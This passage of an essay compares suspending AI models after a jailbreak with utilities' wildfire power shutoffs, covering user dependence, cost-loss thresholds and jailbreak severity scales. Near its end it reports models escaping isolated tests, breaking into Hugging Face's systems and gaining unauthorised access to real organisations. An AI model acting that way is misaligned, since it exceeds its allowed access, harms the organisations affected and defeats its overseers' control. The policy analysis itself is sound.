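Most research on dependence on AI concerns emotional dependence, and much of it began with Replika, an AI companion app. On 3 February 2023, eight weeks before its order against ChatGPT, Italy's Garante ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that children could access sexual content. Replika's owner then removed erotic role-play for users everywhere. Like Anthropic in 2026, the company went well beyond the country or group that the order named. The app kept working, but companions that had flirted with their users now replied "let's change the subject".

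*Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) analysed 12,793 Reddit posts from before and after the change. The share of posts containing terms linked to mental-health problems rose fivefold from a very low base, from 0.13% (4 posts) to 0.65% (63 posts). But the word list was crude. When the researchers read 100 posts on serious mental-health effects, only 34 explicitly described a struggle, though 32 of those blamed the change. Negative posts stayed unusually common for nearly a month, until the data end, so the distress may have lasted longer.

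The Soulmate app shut down in September 2023. Jaime Banks, who studies human relationships with machines, collected written answers from 58 users around that time. Most described the loss as a death, literal or metaphorical, and most coped by copying their companion's personality to recreate it on another service. But Syracuse University, where Banks works, also mentions a few people who were merely disappointed.

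The same wish to keep a particular character appeared in China in July 2026, when the AI service Doubao gave 11 days' notice that it would discontinue user-built agents. In *After the lights go out*, Ling and Zou (2026) followed 114 accounts on the social network Weibo. Of 1,719 posts before the closure, 350 discussed saving records, 228 discussed moving the agent elsewhere, and only 27 discussed using a different AI service as a replacement. These were unusually active posters, so the proportions won't hold for all users.

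A programmer can use any model that writes good code, but a more capable model may be worth nothing to somebody attached to one AI character. The formula in the previous section doesn't account for this, because it assumes that a fallback is worth something to everybody. In *My Boyfriend is AI* (2025), a study of a Reddit community, a user whose companion had changed with the move to GPT-5 wrote that others had managed to transfer their companions, but that doing so seemed almost impossible in their own case.

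It is hard to judge how badly the loss affects people. Alcívar Ponce, Zambrano Vélez and colleagues (2026), in *Emotional Dependency and Parasocial Grief Following the Alteration or Loss*, reviewed 14 studies and found reports of grief, isolation and depressive symptoms. They note that the evidence does not establish dependence on a companion as a clinical disorder. The Replika, Soulmate and Doubao studies rely on what people wrote, which is weaker evidence than hospital records. The evidence is clearer that distress can start on the same day as the loss.

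Unlike in all these cases, the operator in a preventive suspension means to restore the service, but it is uncertain whether that helps users. In an experiment, De Freitas and colleagues asked about 160 users of companion apps to imagine an update that left their companion cold and uninterested. They rated their mourning at 51 out of 100 on average, or 39 if they could switch back. But *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026) found that users who thought a change was reversible got stuck in repeated attempts to fix their companion, while those who had chosen to end the relationship showed more closure. The two findings are compatible because people in the experiment could undo the change whenever they liked, but users of a suspended model have to wait for the operator to restore it.

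### GPT-4o

OpenAI first withdrew GPT-4o on 6–7 August 2025. Users protested, and paying subscribers got it back within days. Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, studied 1,482 posts from the protest. About 27% expressed attachment to the model as a companion, and 13% described practical reliance, such as work built around its particular behaviour. One user who ran a creative business called losing it without notice "a huge blow". The posts came from only 381 accounts, all using the campaign's hashtag, so they show what kinds of dependence exist but not how common each kind is.

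OpenAI later explained that some subscribers had needed more time to switch models for work such as generating creative ideas, and that they preferred GPT-4o's warmth. When OpenAI retired the model in February 2026, 0.1% of users still chose it each day, which is 100,000 people for every 100 million users. That percentage doesn't distinguish people who liked the model's prose from people who relied on it to get through the day, and an operator deciding whether to suspend a service would need to know about the second group.

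There is little research on the people most likely to be in that group. In a case study summarised by A11y Paradise, Anna Hollis, a doctoral researcher in Belfast, describes one disabled user, an autistic businesswoman who lost her Replika companion to a software update. For people with mental-health problems, *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* describes a survey of 283 people who reported bad experiences with companion chatbots, including over-reliance and distress. The review also cites a questionnaire on which 76% of 1,000 chatbot users showed light to moderate dependence, a group too large to help identify the few who would be in danger.

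Kelly, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Discontinuation Effects (AI-DICE)*, suggest looking for people who cannot easily do without the service among those with suicidal thoughts, severe depression, substance use or a recent crisis, and those in places with few clinicians. This seems sensible, but they based the proposal on how human therapists end treatment and have not tested it on people losing a chatbot.

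### Does dependence count against suspending?

One argument against suspension is that it would almost certainly harm dependent users at once, while the harm it would prevent may never happen. For AI used in mental-health care, Kelly and colleagues would prefer some form of continued access to even the best-planned ending.

California allows preventive power shutoffs even though they cut off some people who need electricity for medical reasons. The Medical Baseline register includes 2.7% of customers, so a shutoff affecting 1,000 typical customers will cut off about 27 registered customers, plus others with medical needs who never enrolled. Utilities could hardly ever shut off power if one dependent household were enough to rule it out. CPUC's *Decision Addressing the Late 2019 Public Safety Power Shutoffs* (2021) acknowledges that shutoffs create "an entirely separate set of safety concerns".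 It still allows them as a last resort, and tells utilities to immediately improve their communication with people who need electricity for medical reasons.

A preventive power shutoff can also protect the customers who depend most on electricity. Someone on home oxygen in a dry canyon loses power, but would also find it harder than most to escape a fire. With AI, the people who lose a service they depend on may not be the people the suspension protects. The fear in June 2026 was of cyberattacks, whose victims might never have used Fable 5. Few people can have become dependent on it in three days, but more would depend on an older model. This doesn't make such a suspension wrong, but it gives dependent users a stronger claim to help, since they lose the service for other people's safety.

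A more radical reply is that dependence on the service is itself the harm. OECD's *OpenAI Faces Lawsuits After GPT-4o AI Companion Linked to Mental Health Harms* records eight lawsuits alleging that the model's overly affirming answers contributed to suicides and mental-health crises. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports one researcher's warning that a model tuned to users' emotions can lead them to fight its removal, which would make the attachment a safety problem. Electricity has no equivalent, since an oxygen concentrator does not create its owner's need for oxygen.

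If the allegations are right, the August 2025 protest is poor evidence that users were better off with GPT-4o, but cutting them off overnight may still have been unsafe. The same person could be harmed both by using a model and by losing it suddenly. To find out which is worse, researchers would have to follow users for months after a withdrawal, but the Replika data cover less than four weeks and Lai's only nine days. That argument also doesn't apply to people who relied on GPT-4o for their work.

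The most convincing view is that dependent users should receive support rather than remain exposed to the risk. Its weakness is that the support has to be in place before the suspension, as the late generators show. If it isn't, the operator should count the full harm to dependent users when deciding whether to suspend.

Some of the support for AI users would be cheap to provide. Doubao gave users extra time after the closure to save their conversations and their agents' details. Kelly and colleagues recommend that even an abrupt ending come with a short message that explains the reason, treats distress as reasonable and points to other help. But if the danger lies in users' attachment to a companion, helping them rebuild the same companion elsewhere may recreate the danger.

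### A register for an AI service

An AI provider could easily register dependent organisations. A hospital or an emergency service could declare its dependence in its contract and name somebody to call. Individuals are harder to register, because their reasons for depending on the service are private.

PG&E finds these people in two ways, and AI companies could use versions of both. PG&E's *Would a power outage impact your health, safety or independence?* invites customers to come forward, including those who need support but don't qualify for Medical Baseline. The company also uses its statistical model to guess who else might qualify. An AI company could guess far better, since it may hold years of a user's conversations. In most markets, OpenAI already predicts which ChatGPT users are under 18. But keeping a list of lonely, ill or suicidal users, based on what they typed in confidence,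 would seriously invade their privacy even if the list never leaked. A provider can respond to signs of crisis as they appear, such as by showing a link to a crisis line, without keeping a list.

A voluntary register could ask users only for contact details and a preferred fallback, not a diagnosis. Judging by Medical Baseline, it would miss most of the people it was meant for. It might also attract people who didn't need it. During the pandemic, California's utilities stopped asking for medical certification, and PG&E afterwards could not tell how many ineligible customers had enrolled. Ineligible enrolment in an electricity program costs some money. With an AI service, attackers would register too if it let them keep using a suspended model, so registration should bring earlier warning and a better fallback but never continued access.

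Utilities also face pressure to share their lists. A bill in the California Legislature's 2019–20 session would have required them to give local governments, on request, information on Medical Baseline customers who might lose power, subject to privacy law. Officials may need an address to check on someone or bring a battery. An AI provider can deliver most of its help online, so it has less reason to share users' names.

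Many dependent users would not appear on the model provider's register, because they reach the model through another company's product, such as a companion app. That company knows who they are, or could ask, so it is better placed to keep the register. But it can warn them only if the model provider warns it first.

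## How high the risk must be before suspending

The more harm a suspension would do, including to users who depend on the service, the greater the danger must be to justify it. Decision theory has a simple rule for how much greater, which meteorologists call the cost-loss model. A standard example is a fruit grower deciding whether a frost forecast justifies paying to heat the orchard.

### The cost-loss rule

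Suppose an operator fears one particular disaster over the next few days. Four quantities matter:

- *p*, the probability of the disaster if the service stays on
- *L*, the loss if it happens
- *r*, the share of the risk that a suspension removes
- *C*, the cost of the suspension, which users bear whether or not the disaster was coming

If the service stays on, the expected loss is *p* × *L*. If the operator suspends it, the cost is *C* for certain plus whatever risk remains, or *C* + *p* × (1 − *r*) × *L*. Suspending is better when the second total is smaller, which simplifies to:

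**p × r × L > C**

Dividing both sides by *r* × *L* gives the rule to suspend when *p* is greater than *C* / (*r* × *L*). If a suspension removes the whole risk, this threshold is the cost-loss ratio, *C* / *L*.

If a power shutoff would cost $500 million (less than the estimates for October 2019) and a fire would cost $16.5 billion (about what the reinsurer Munich Re estimated for the 2018 Camp Fire), the threshold is 500 / 16,500, or about 3%. If the shutoff would remove only half the risk, perhaps because the fire could also start some other way, the threshold doubles to about 6%.

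The less a suspension costs, the lower the risk needed to justify it. If the utility can remove all the risk by cutting off only the most exposed lines, at a cost of $50 million, the threshold falls to 0.3%. A good fallback for an AI service also lowers the threshold, because it reduces *C*.

The probability of disaster and the cost of suspension must cover the same period. A 3% chance of disaster within a year doesn't justify a ten-day suspension costing $500 million, because the chance of disaster during those ten days is only about 0.08% if the risk is spread evenly over the year.

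### Why a quiet outcome proves little

If a utility shuts off the power when the risk of a disaster is exactly 3%, it could have left the power on without a disaster 97 times in 100. At 6%, the shutoff is clearly right and saves an expected $490 million, but the power could still have stayed on without a disaster 94 times in 100. Anyone who judges each shutoff by what happened next will therefore count nearly all the correct ones as mistakes.

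A long run of false alarms is only slightly more informative. Suppose an operator suspends service 33 times, each time at a true risk of 3%, and together the suspensions cause as much loss as one disaster would. There is a 37% chance that none of them prevented a disaster. If the operator had exaggerated the danger tenfold, and the true risk was 0.3% each time, that chance would be 91%. So 33 false alarms in a row should make people somewhat suspicious of the operator, but they are far from proof that it exaggerated.

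Even this assumes that someone can tell afterwards whether a disaster was coming. That is partly possible with power lines, because crews inspect a line before switching it back on, and a branch lying across it shows where it might have sparked if the power had been on. An AI company can search its logs for people who used a jailbreak before the suspension, but it can't see what others would have done with it the following week.

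### Waiting for better information

The rule treats suspension as a single decision, but an operator can often learn more within a day or two, and being able to act on that information has its own value.

Suppose researchers report a jailbreak, and an AI company estimates a 4% chance of a $16.5 billion disaster over the next ten days, with the risk spread evenly over those days. Suspending the service costs $50 million a day and removes all the risk. One day of testing will show whether the jailbreak is serious. There is a one-in-five chance that it is, in which case the chance of disaster over the ten days is 20%. Otherwise, the jailbreak is harmless.

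| Choice | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Never suspend | $660 million |
| Suspend for all ten days | $500 million |
| Stay on for a day while testing, then suspend only if it is serious | $156 million |
| Suspend for a day while testing, then restore unless it is serious | $140 million |

Either plan that uses the test has less than a third of the expected cost of the ten-day suspension, which the simple rule favours because 4% is above the 3% threshold. Both plans include a one-in-five chance of a further nine-day suspension, which adds $90 million to the expected cost. They differ only in the first day, when keeping the service on carries an expected loss of $66 million and suspending it has a certain cost of $50 million.

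If switching costs add $30 million to every suspension, the order of the last two options reverses. Keeping the service on during the test then costs $162 million, slightly less than the other option's $170 million.

Waiting for a test result is useless if the test takes longer than the danger lasts, or if no result would change the decision. Utilities don't have to run a test, because forecasts improve as a windstorm approaches. In June 2026, Anthropic spent about two weeks reviewing the jailbreak report with the government and Amazon, and the models were off throughout. Part of the review was checking whether older models could find the same flaws. That check seems to require only days of work, so a shorter suspension might have provided most of the same information.

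### Harm that cannot be undone

An operator can restore a suspended service but can't undo a fire that destroys a town. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed that, while information is still arriving, it is worth giving up some benefit to avoid a step that can't be reversed, even for somebody who doesn't mind risk.

The last row of the table already includes this benefit, because a one-day suspension keeps both options open until the test result arrives. Adding it separately would count it twice. A decision-maker may still want to give irreversible losses extra weight, because money can't make up for deaths and a very large loss may ruin people whom nobody can afford to compensate. Counting each dollar of such a loss as two would halve the threshold in the example, from 3% to 1.5%. The choice of weight is a value judgement, and stating it openly is better than hiding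 it in an inflated probability.

The same weight belongs on both sides. If a shutoff kills somebody whose oxygen concentrator has stopped, that is irreversible too.

For AI, the fact that some harm can't be undone is a reason to suspend a service early or not at all. Once an attacker has used a jailbreak to find a flaw in somebody's software, the attacker will still know about the flaw after the model is switched off. The longer a usable jailbreak has circulated, the smaller the share of the risk a suspension can remove, so the threshold for suspending should be higher.

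### How utilities set their thresholds

Utilities measure the conditions that produce catastrophic fires, mainly wind speed, humidity and the moisture in dead and living plants, because no instrument measures the probability of such a fire. A fire-potential index combines such measurements into one number for a district, and computer models simulate where a fire would spread and what it would burn.

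California's three large utilities combine these factors differently. The figures below date from the early 2020s, and the utilities revise their criteria as they improve their lines and models.

PG&E comes closest to estimating *p* directly. For each small area, it multiplies the modelled probability that wind will cause a fault that starts a fire by the modelled probability that the fire will become catastrophic. It has given customers simpler criteria: humidity of roughly 30% or less, sustained winds above about 20 mph, and gusts above 30 to 40 mph.

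Southern California Edison has used wind speed limits, combined with a fire-potential index, to decide when to shut off power. For bare wires, the limits were usually sustained winds of 31 mph or gusts of 46 mph, the strength at which the National Weather Service issues a wind advisory. They were lower for lines where such winds are rare. For insulated wires, which are less likely to start a fire in the same wind, the limits rose to sustained winds of 40 mph or gusts of 58 mph.

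SDG&E considers its fire-potential index, how unusual the forecast gusts are for the particular line, the condition of the equipment, and reports from field observers, rather than relying on one wind speed for its whole territory. This uses more local knowledge but makes it harder for an outsider to predict a shutoff or check the decision afterwards.

A wind-speed limit alone does not account for *C*. In the same wind and brush, a utility using only that limit would treat a line that serves ten holiday cabins the same as one that serves a hospital.

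Noah Rhodes, Lewis Ntaimo and Line Roald considered both fire risk and lost power in *Balancing Wildfire Risk and Power Outages Through Optimized Power Shut-Offs* (2021). Their program selects which parts of a network to switch off to deliver as much power as possible while keeping the total fire risk low. A weight sets how much delivered power a given reduction in risk is worth. On a test network placed in Southern California, the program delivered more power at lower risk than two simpler methods modelled on what utilities do. This is possible because a network often has more than one route to a town, so switching off a dangerous line may not interrupt anyone's power if another line can carry it. A rule that considers each line separately does not account for these other routes.

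The weight in such a program serves the same purpose as the cost-loss ratio. The program can't determine it, so somebody still has to decide how many customers may lose power to avoid a given amount of danger.

### The cost that utilities left out

After investigating the shutoffs of autumn 2019, the CPUC found in June 2021 that all three utilities had largely failed to identify the dangers of cutting the power, including obvious ones to schoolchildren, businesses and people who need electricity for medical reasons. They also had not weighed those dangers against the fire risk before deciding, although they had been required to do so since 2012. The commission called their efforts "grossly deficient and even non-existent".

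TURN, a consumer group that focused on this one question, provided the most persuasive evidence. It used its legal right to demand documents and concluded that neither PG&E nor SDG&E had done a cost-benefit analysis or had any working papers to support one. Other critics pointed out that PG&E's reports on the harm to customers included little more than the number who would lose power. The utilities barely contested these findings.

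The utilities' work on the fire danger was much better. When the commission's consumer advocates asked SDG&E how it decided on a shutoff, the company could describe its criteria in detail. In terms of the rule, the utilities had studied *p* and *L* with some care but treated *C* as zero, which makes any danger enough to justify a shutoff. The commission thought that this omission might have led to more shutoffs than necessary.

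The utilities also had a financial reason to shut off power at a lower risk. The CPUC's decision includes their estimates of revenue lost to shutoffs in 2019: $13.8 million for PG&E, $563,000 for Southern California Edison, and about $226,000 for SDG&E. Estimates of what customers lost in a single October shutoff start at around $850 million. Leaving aside the bill credits it later gave some customers, PG&E lost less than 2% of what its customers did, and under the old rules it could recover even that through its rates. But if its lines had started a fire, it could have owed billions. A company comparing a cost of $13.8 million with a loss of $16.5 billion would shut off the power at a risk of 0.08%, which is 1/36 of the threshold in the example.

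An AI company may have the opposite bias. It loses revenue from the first hour of a suspension, while the victims of a cyberattack may never learn which model the attacker used. A company that considered only its own money would probably set the threshold too high.

The commission ordered utilities to quantify the harm that shutoffs do to the public, and to explain after every event how they had weighed it and what threshold they had used. Until they could show that they had improved, utilities also had to give up the revenue from power they didn't sell during shutoffs (CPUC, 2021). Judging by the 2019 figures, this penalty was small, and the reporting duty probably mattered more. Small Business Utility Advocates, another critic, argued that the duty's purpose was to show that the utility had weighed the harm beforehand, and that a justification written afterwards would not be enough.

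PG&E and Southern California Edison have since built tools that compare the expected harm from a fire with the expected harm from a shutoff. For each circuit, the tools combine deaths, injuries, lost service and financial damage into one score for the fire and another for the shutoff. The scores depend heavily on assumptions about how much harm a blackout does, and there was little evidence on this before Wilner and colleagues' hospital study. Still, a rough estimate of *C* is much better than assuming it is zero, especially when the two scores are far apart.

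### What AI companies have promised

Most large AI developers set their own kind of threshold in a published safety framework, which sets out the dangerous capabilities they watch for and what they will do if a model has one. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, counts twelve such frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, including those of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

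Nearly all of these thresholds concern capabilities. *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, distinguishes capability thresholds from risk thresholds. A capability threshold is something a model can do that might create unacceptable risk if nothing is done to reduce it. The cost-loss rule produces a risk threshold, which is a number for something such as the likelihood or severity of an outcome.

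Capability thresholds suit the decision to release a model, because the company can test it first. They are less useful for a model already in service, whose capabilities may stay the same while its safeguards fail. Fable 5 had the same capabilities on 12 June as on 9 June, but between those dates somebody reported a way past its safeguards.

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2025, was unusually explicit about released models. If a model in use needed stronger safeguards than it had, and temporary measures couldn't make the risk acceptable, Anthropic would suspend it and offer a less capable model until the safeguards were ready. The trigger for this preventive suspension was a judgement that the safeguards were inadequate, and the policy specified no probability or amount of harm. The 2025 frameworks of OpenAI and Google DeepMind concentrated on whether safeguards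 were good enough to release a model, and they also gave no figure at which the company would withdraw one.

Companies have since updated their frameworks, but the gap seems to remain. *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), a report card by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, found the new versions more complete but with "weak teeth". Some still lacked quantitative thresholds or didn't make clear who had authority to decide. The institute also urged Anthropic to reverse part of version 3.0 of its policy.

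The US government's criteria are no easier to find. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the White House completed a voluntary framework in August 2026 for testing the hacking abilities of advanced models. *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the White House is not releasing the framework to the public. If the framework contains a danger threshold at which officials would want a model switched off, businesses that depend on the model can't plan around that threshold.

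### Scoring a jailbreak

In early July 2026, Anthropic expanded the four criteria it had proposed on 30 June into a draft scale called Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS). In that draft, Anthropic defines the criteria as follows:

- **Capability gain:** how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have. The top score is for output at the level of an expert, or output that greatly speeds up an expert's work. If the score is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak counts as harmless.
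- **Breadth:** how many kinds of target or attack the same technique works on. A technique that works on only one software flaw scores zero.
- **Ease of weaponisation:** how little work and skill it takes to get from knowing the technique to a working attack.
- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker could get hold of the technique. One that took specialists months to find, or that a trusted reporter has kept secret, scores zero.

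The scores add up to a level from CJS-0 (none) to CJS-4 (critical), each meant to be several times worse than the one below. In *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, Mitchell (2026) gives as examples a publicly shared prompt that switches off a model's safeguards for many kinds of attack (CJS-4) and a harmless demonstration of a common database attack, of the sort found in tutorials (CJS-0).

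Adding the scores makes sense because risk is a product. An attack that is twice as damaging and twice as likely is four times as bad. On a scale where each step multiplies the danger, adding scores amounts to multiplying the quantities behind them. A capability gain of zero ends the calculation because it makes the whole product zero.

A jailbreak's score can change even if the model doesn't. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover Log4Shell just before then would have been serious. Today every security scanner detects the flaw, so the same answer from the same model would score CJS-0. The June jailbreak would also score CJS-0 if, as Anthropic says, older models could do the same things.

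Assessors may raise the calculated level, for example because no fix is available in the near future, but they may never lower it. Raising it for that reason is sensible in practice, but it mixes the severity of an attack with the need to suspend the service. The lack of a fix prolongs the danger and leaves the operator with fewer alternatives to suspension, but it doesn't make an attack any worse on the day it happens.

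The draft doesn't specify the level of risk at which a company should suspend a model. The June proposal comes closest to setting a trigger. In it, Anthropic promised to begin preliminary mitigations immediately after confirming a jailbreak of the most severe class. Its example was a jailbreak that attackers were already using to devastate power grids or banks, which is too late for prevention. The promised "mitigations" also need not involve switching anything off.

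Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, had published a rival scheme in *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026) on 26 June. It assesses jailbreaks by their universality, depth, unlocks and diffusion. Most of these overlap with Anthropic's criteria, except depth, which is whether a jailbreak works for one exchange, a whole conversation, or a long task that the model carries out as an agent. Hayum also lists possible responses in order of strength, from patching the jailbreak, through repairing the safeguards more widely and restricting access to people with verified identities, to cutting off the public. He argues that the response should match the severity, but doesn't specify the response for each level of severity.

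By November the work had moved to the industry body. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, reports that the Frontier Model Forum has proposed a rating system covering capability gain, scope and ease of deployment. Its model is the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), the standard severity score for software flaws, which was also the model for Anthropic's proposal according to Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*

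The history of CVSS suggests that a severity score needs a separate estimate of likelihood. CVSS rates how bad a security flaw would be if somebody exploited it, but many flaws with high scores are never exploited. The organisation that maintains CVSS therefore publishes a second score, which estimates the chance that attackers will exploit a flaw within the next 30 days.

A severity score could produce a suspension threshold if each level were assigned a dollar value for expected damage. Suppose, using invented figures, that a CJS-2 jailbreak causes an expected $2 million of damage a day and each level is five times worse than the last, so CJS-3 causes $10 million a day and CJS-4 causes $50 million. If the model has five million users who would each lose $1 a day by moving to a fallback, suspending it costs $5 million a day. A suspension that removed all the risk would then be justified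 at CJS-3 but not at CJS-2. If there were no fallback and the service were worth $4 a day to each user, suspension would cost $20 million a day and would be justified only at CJS-4. No single severity level can therefore be the right trigger for every model.

### Estimating risk without a weather record

The main objection to this is that nobody knows *p* for an AI model, because AI has no counterpart to a utility's weather readings and records of past fires. No AI model has yet caused a disaster on the scale that people fear, and a newly discovered jailbreak has no history. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) acknowledges that companies have to prepare for risks that "have not yet emerged". On this view, putting a number into the cost-loss rule only makes a guess look precise.

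The objection is right that a precise figure for the risk would be false. The lack of a disaster so far doesn't help much either. By a common statistical rule of thumb, if something has not happened in *n* independent trials, its probability per trial is probably below 3/*n*. A model that has run for a year without a disaster has completed about 36 ten-day periods, so the risk in any such period is probably below about 8%. Lowering that limit to 3% would take 100 periods without a disaster, or nearly three years, and a new jailbreak would make much of that record irrelevant.

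Applying the rule requires knowing only whether the risk is above or below the threshold, not its precise value. Suppose the threshold is 3%. Careful people who disagree about whether the danger is 0.1% or 1% can still agree to leave the service on, and if their estimates run from 5% to 20%, they can agree to suspend it. A day of testing is most valuable when the estimates fall on both sides of the threshold, because only then is the decision still open.

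Utilities also simplify the problem by breaking it into steps: the wind damages a line, the line ignites the grass, and the fire spreads. For AI, the steps might be that someone gets past the safeguards, the person intends harm, the model's help makes the attack possible, and the attack succeeds.

Researchers can now measure the first of these quite well. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* puts the chance that a single attempt will break a model's safeguards against helping with chemical weapons at 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. If attempts were independent, the chance that at least one of ten would succeed would be 44% for the first model and 13% for the second. Real attempts are not independent, since attackers learn from failure and some requests may never get through. FAR.AI, a safety non-profit, measures the cost to an attacker instead. In *Introducing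 the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), it reports that Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood its attacks, while Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each broke for less than $300.

The later steps are much harder to measure. Nobody has a good count of the people who would launch a serious attack if they had the right model. If three of the steps are each uncertain by a factor of ten, their product could be uncertain by a factor of a thousand, and a range that wide will often straddle the threshold. Using ranges is therefore a good reply when the danger is plainly low or high, but a weaker one in the cases people are likely to argue about.

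Near misses are another source of evidence. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from an isolated test and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* notes that the models were running with reduced safeguards and that nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face. Anthropic then searched its own records, and its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* describes three cases in which a Claude model had gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems.

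Calculating a rate of near misses requires counting the occasions on which one could have happened. *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and identified four evaluations in which its models had reached the open internet. Dividing four by 481 million is not very informative, because in most of those transcripts the model probably had no route to the internet. All four evaluations came from the same outside partner, so the share of that partner's evaluations that went wrong would be more useful. The incidents are also poor evidence of how often a member of the public would misuse a jailbroken model, because they happened in testing and the models acted on their own.

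The third reply is to agree on triggers in advance. The people who choose a trigger have time to debate the risk, so nobody has to estimate a probability under pressure. OpenAI has adopted one for models still in training. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, training stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, and the company can halt the output of research jobs within 35 seconds of an order. No customer depends on a model in training, so *C* is small and a very sensitive trigger makes sense. The same trigger would need much more evidence to justify its use on a service with millions of users.

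The trigger for suspending a public AI service might combine the severity of the risk with the lack of an alternative to suspension. For example, a company could commit to suspending a model if an independent tester reproduces a jailbreak at CJS-3 or above and no patch works within 48 hours. Users would know what to expect, and the company would find it harder to talk itself out of acting. The company could set these thresholds by rough judgement at first and revise them with experience, as utilities have done with their wind-speed thresholds.

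Such a trigger depends on who confirms the severity. According to Gleave's *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, AI companies listen when outsiders report a jailbreak, but they dispute how serious it is, set their own timetable for repairs, and don't guarantee to act. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which reports such findings, so this is one side's account. But a company that would lose revenue from a CJS-3 score has an obvious incentive to assign a CJS-2, and a rival has an equally obvious incentive to assign a CJS-3.

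## Whether a suspension lowers the risk

Under the cost-loss rule, a suspension that removes none of the danger is never justified. A wire without current can't set fire to grass, so a utility can expect to remove nearly all the fire danger from any line it switches off. An AI company can't expect the same of a suspension, because people who want to misuse its model may use another.

### Removed, displaced and created risk

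Suppose attackers using one AI model would do an expected $100 million of damage over the next ten days. If the company suspends the model, some of them give up, and the damage they would have done is the risk removed. Others switch to different models, and the damage they still do is the risk displaced. Any new harm the suspension causes, perhaps because people who repair software have lost the model too, is the risk created.

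Suppose attackers using a model would do $100 million of damage, and that if it were suspended, those who switch to substitutes would still do $60 million. The model's added risk is the remaining $40 million. If the suspension itself causes $10 million of new harm, it lowers the total harm by $30 million. With better substitutes, the attackers who switch might do $95 million of damage, which leaves an added risk of $5 million. The same suspension would then increase the total harm by $5 million, even though the model is as dangerous as before. Proof that a model can do something dangerous is therefore not enough to justify suspending it.

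If five equally capable models are available, the risk each one adds to that of the other four is close to zero, and every company can truthfully say that suspending its own model would achieve almost nothing. The five together may still be very dangerous, so low added risk is a poor argument against acting on all of them, even though it is a good one against suspending one model alone.

Switching off a power line doesn't expose other lines to more wind, so a shutoff shifts very little risk elsewhere. The open questions for electricity are how much fire risk a shutoff removes and how much other risk it creates.

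### What crews find on the lines

Before restoring power, crews inspect the lines on foot, by vehicle or from helicopters to look for damage. California's utilities must include the wind damage they find in their report on each shutoff. PG&E counts broken equipment, such as a fallen wire, separately from hazards, such as a branch resting on a wire that is still intact. After the shutoff of 9–12 October 2019, PG&E reported more than 100 places where wind had damaged its system.

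The damage crews find on power lines after a shutoff is the best direct evidence that shutoffs prevent fires, but each damaged spot is only a place where a fire might have started. Suppose crews find 100 damaged spots, one in ten would have started a fire, and one in fifty of those fires would have become catastrophic. The shutoff would then have prevented an average of ten fires and 0.2 catastrophes, so it would take about five such shutoffs to prevent one catastrophe. These rates are invented, and the second could be much higher in extreme wind. The count of damaged spots can also be too low, because a branch that blows against a wire and away again may leave no trace.

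Simulating how a fire would have spread from each damaged spot in that day's weather gives a better estimate than counting the spots. Comparing the years before and after a utility adopts shutoffs is less helpful. SDG&E has not had another catastrophe like the one in 2007, but it has also replaced wooden poles with steel ones, buried some lines and installed weather stations, so the improvement can't all be attributed to shutoffs.

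A shutoff can also miss the power line that starts a fire. On 23 October 2019, PG&E cut power to local lines near Geyserville, north of San Francisco, but left a high-voltage transmission line on. The state fire agency, Cal Fire, concluded that this line started the Kincade Fire, which burned 77,758 acres and destroyed 374 buildings.

### Three fires that started with the power on

The Camp Fire of 8 November 2018 destroyed most of the town of Paradise and killed 85 people. PG&E had warned customers two days earlier that it might cut the power, then decided that the weather didn't meet its criteria. Investigators traced the fire to a worn hook, nearly a century old, that broke and dropped a live wire from a transmission tower. In 2020 PG&E pleaded guilty to 84 counts of involuntary manslaughter and one of unlawfully starting a fire. Replacing the hook would have prevented the fire, but the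 cancelled shutoff probably would not have, because PG&E's programme at the time didn't cover transmission lines of that voltage.

The fire that killed 102 people in Lahaina, Hawaii, on 8 August 2023 is a stronger case for shutoffs. Hawaiian Electric had no programme for cutting power in dangerous winds. The Maui Fire Department and the federal Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives concluded in 2024 that current returning to broken lines had started a fire that morning. Firefighters believed they had put it out, but it flared up again in the afternoon, when the lines had been dead for hours. If that is right, a shutoff lasting until crews had checked the lines would probably have prevented the disaster. The company and other defendants agreed to settle for about $4 billion, so no trial decided who was at fault.

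The Eaton Fire killed 19 people in and around Altadena, near Los Angeles, in January 2025. Southern California Edison had switched off local lines just west of Eaton Canyon but kept its transmission lines on. The company said a leading theory was that a line unused since 1971 had picked up current from live lines nearby. The US government sued Edison in September 2025, alleging negligence, but a year after the fire the official investigators had not published a cause and no court had ruled on one. If the theory is correct, only switching off the neighbouring transmission lines would have prevented the fire, and such lines may supply whole cities.

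Of these three fires, only Lahaina seems clearly preventable by the kind of shutoff that utilities were using at the time. All three are also famous because they were disasters. The many windy days when the power stayed on and nothing burned get little attention, so these fires are weak evidence of how often a shutoff prevents one.

### New dangers in the dark

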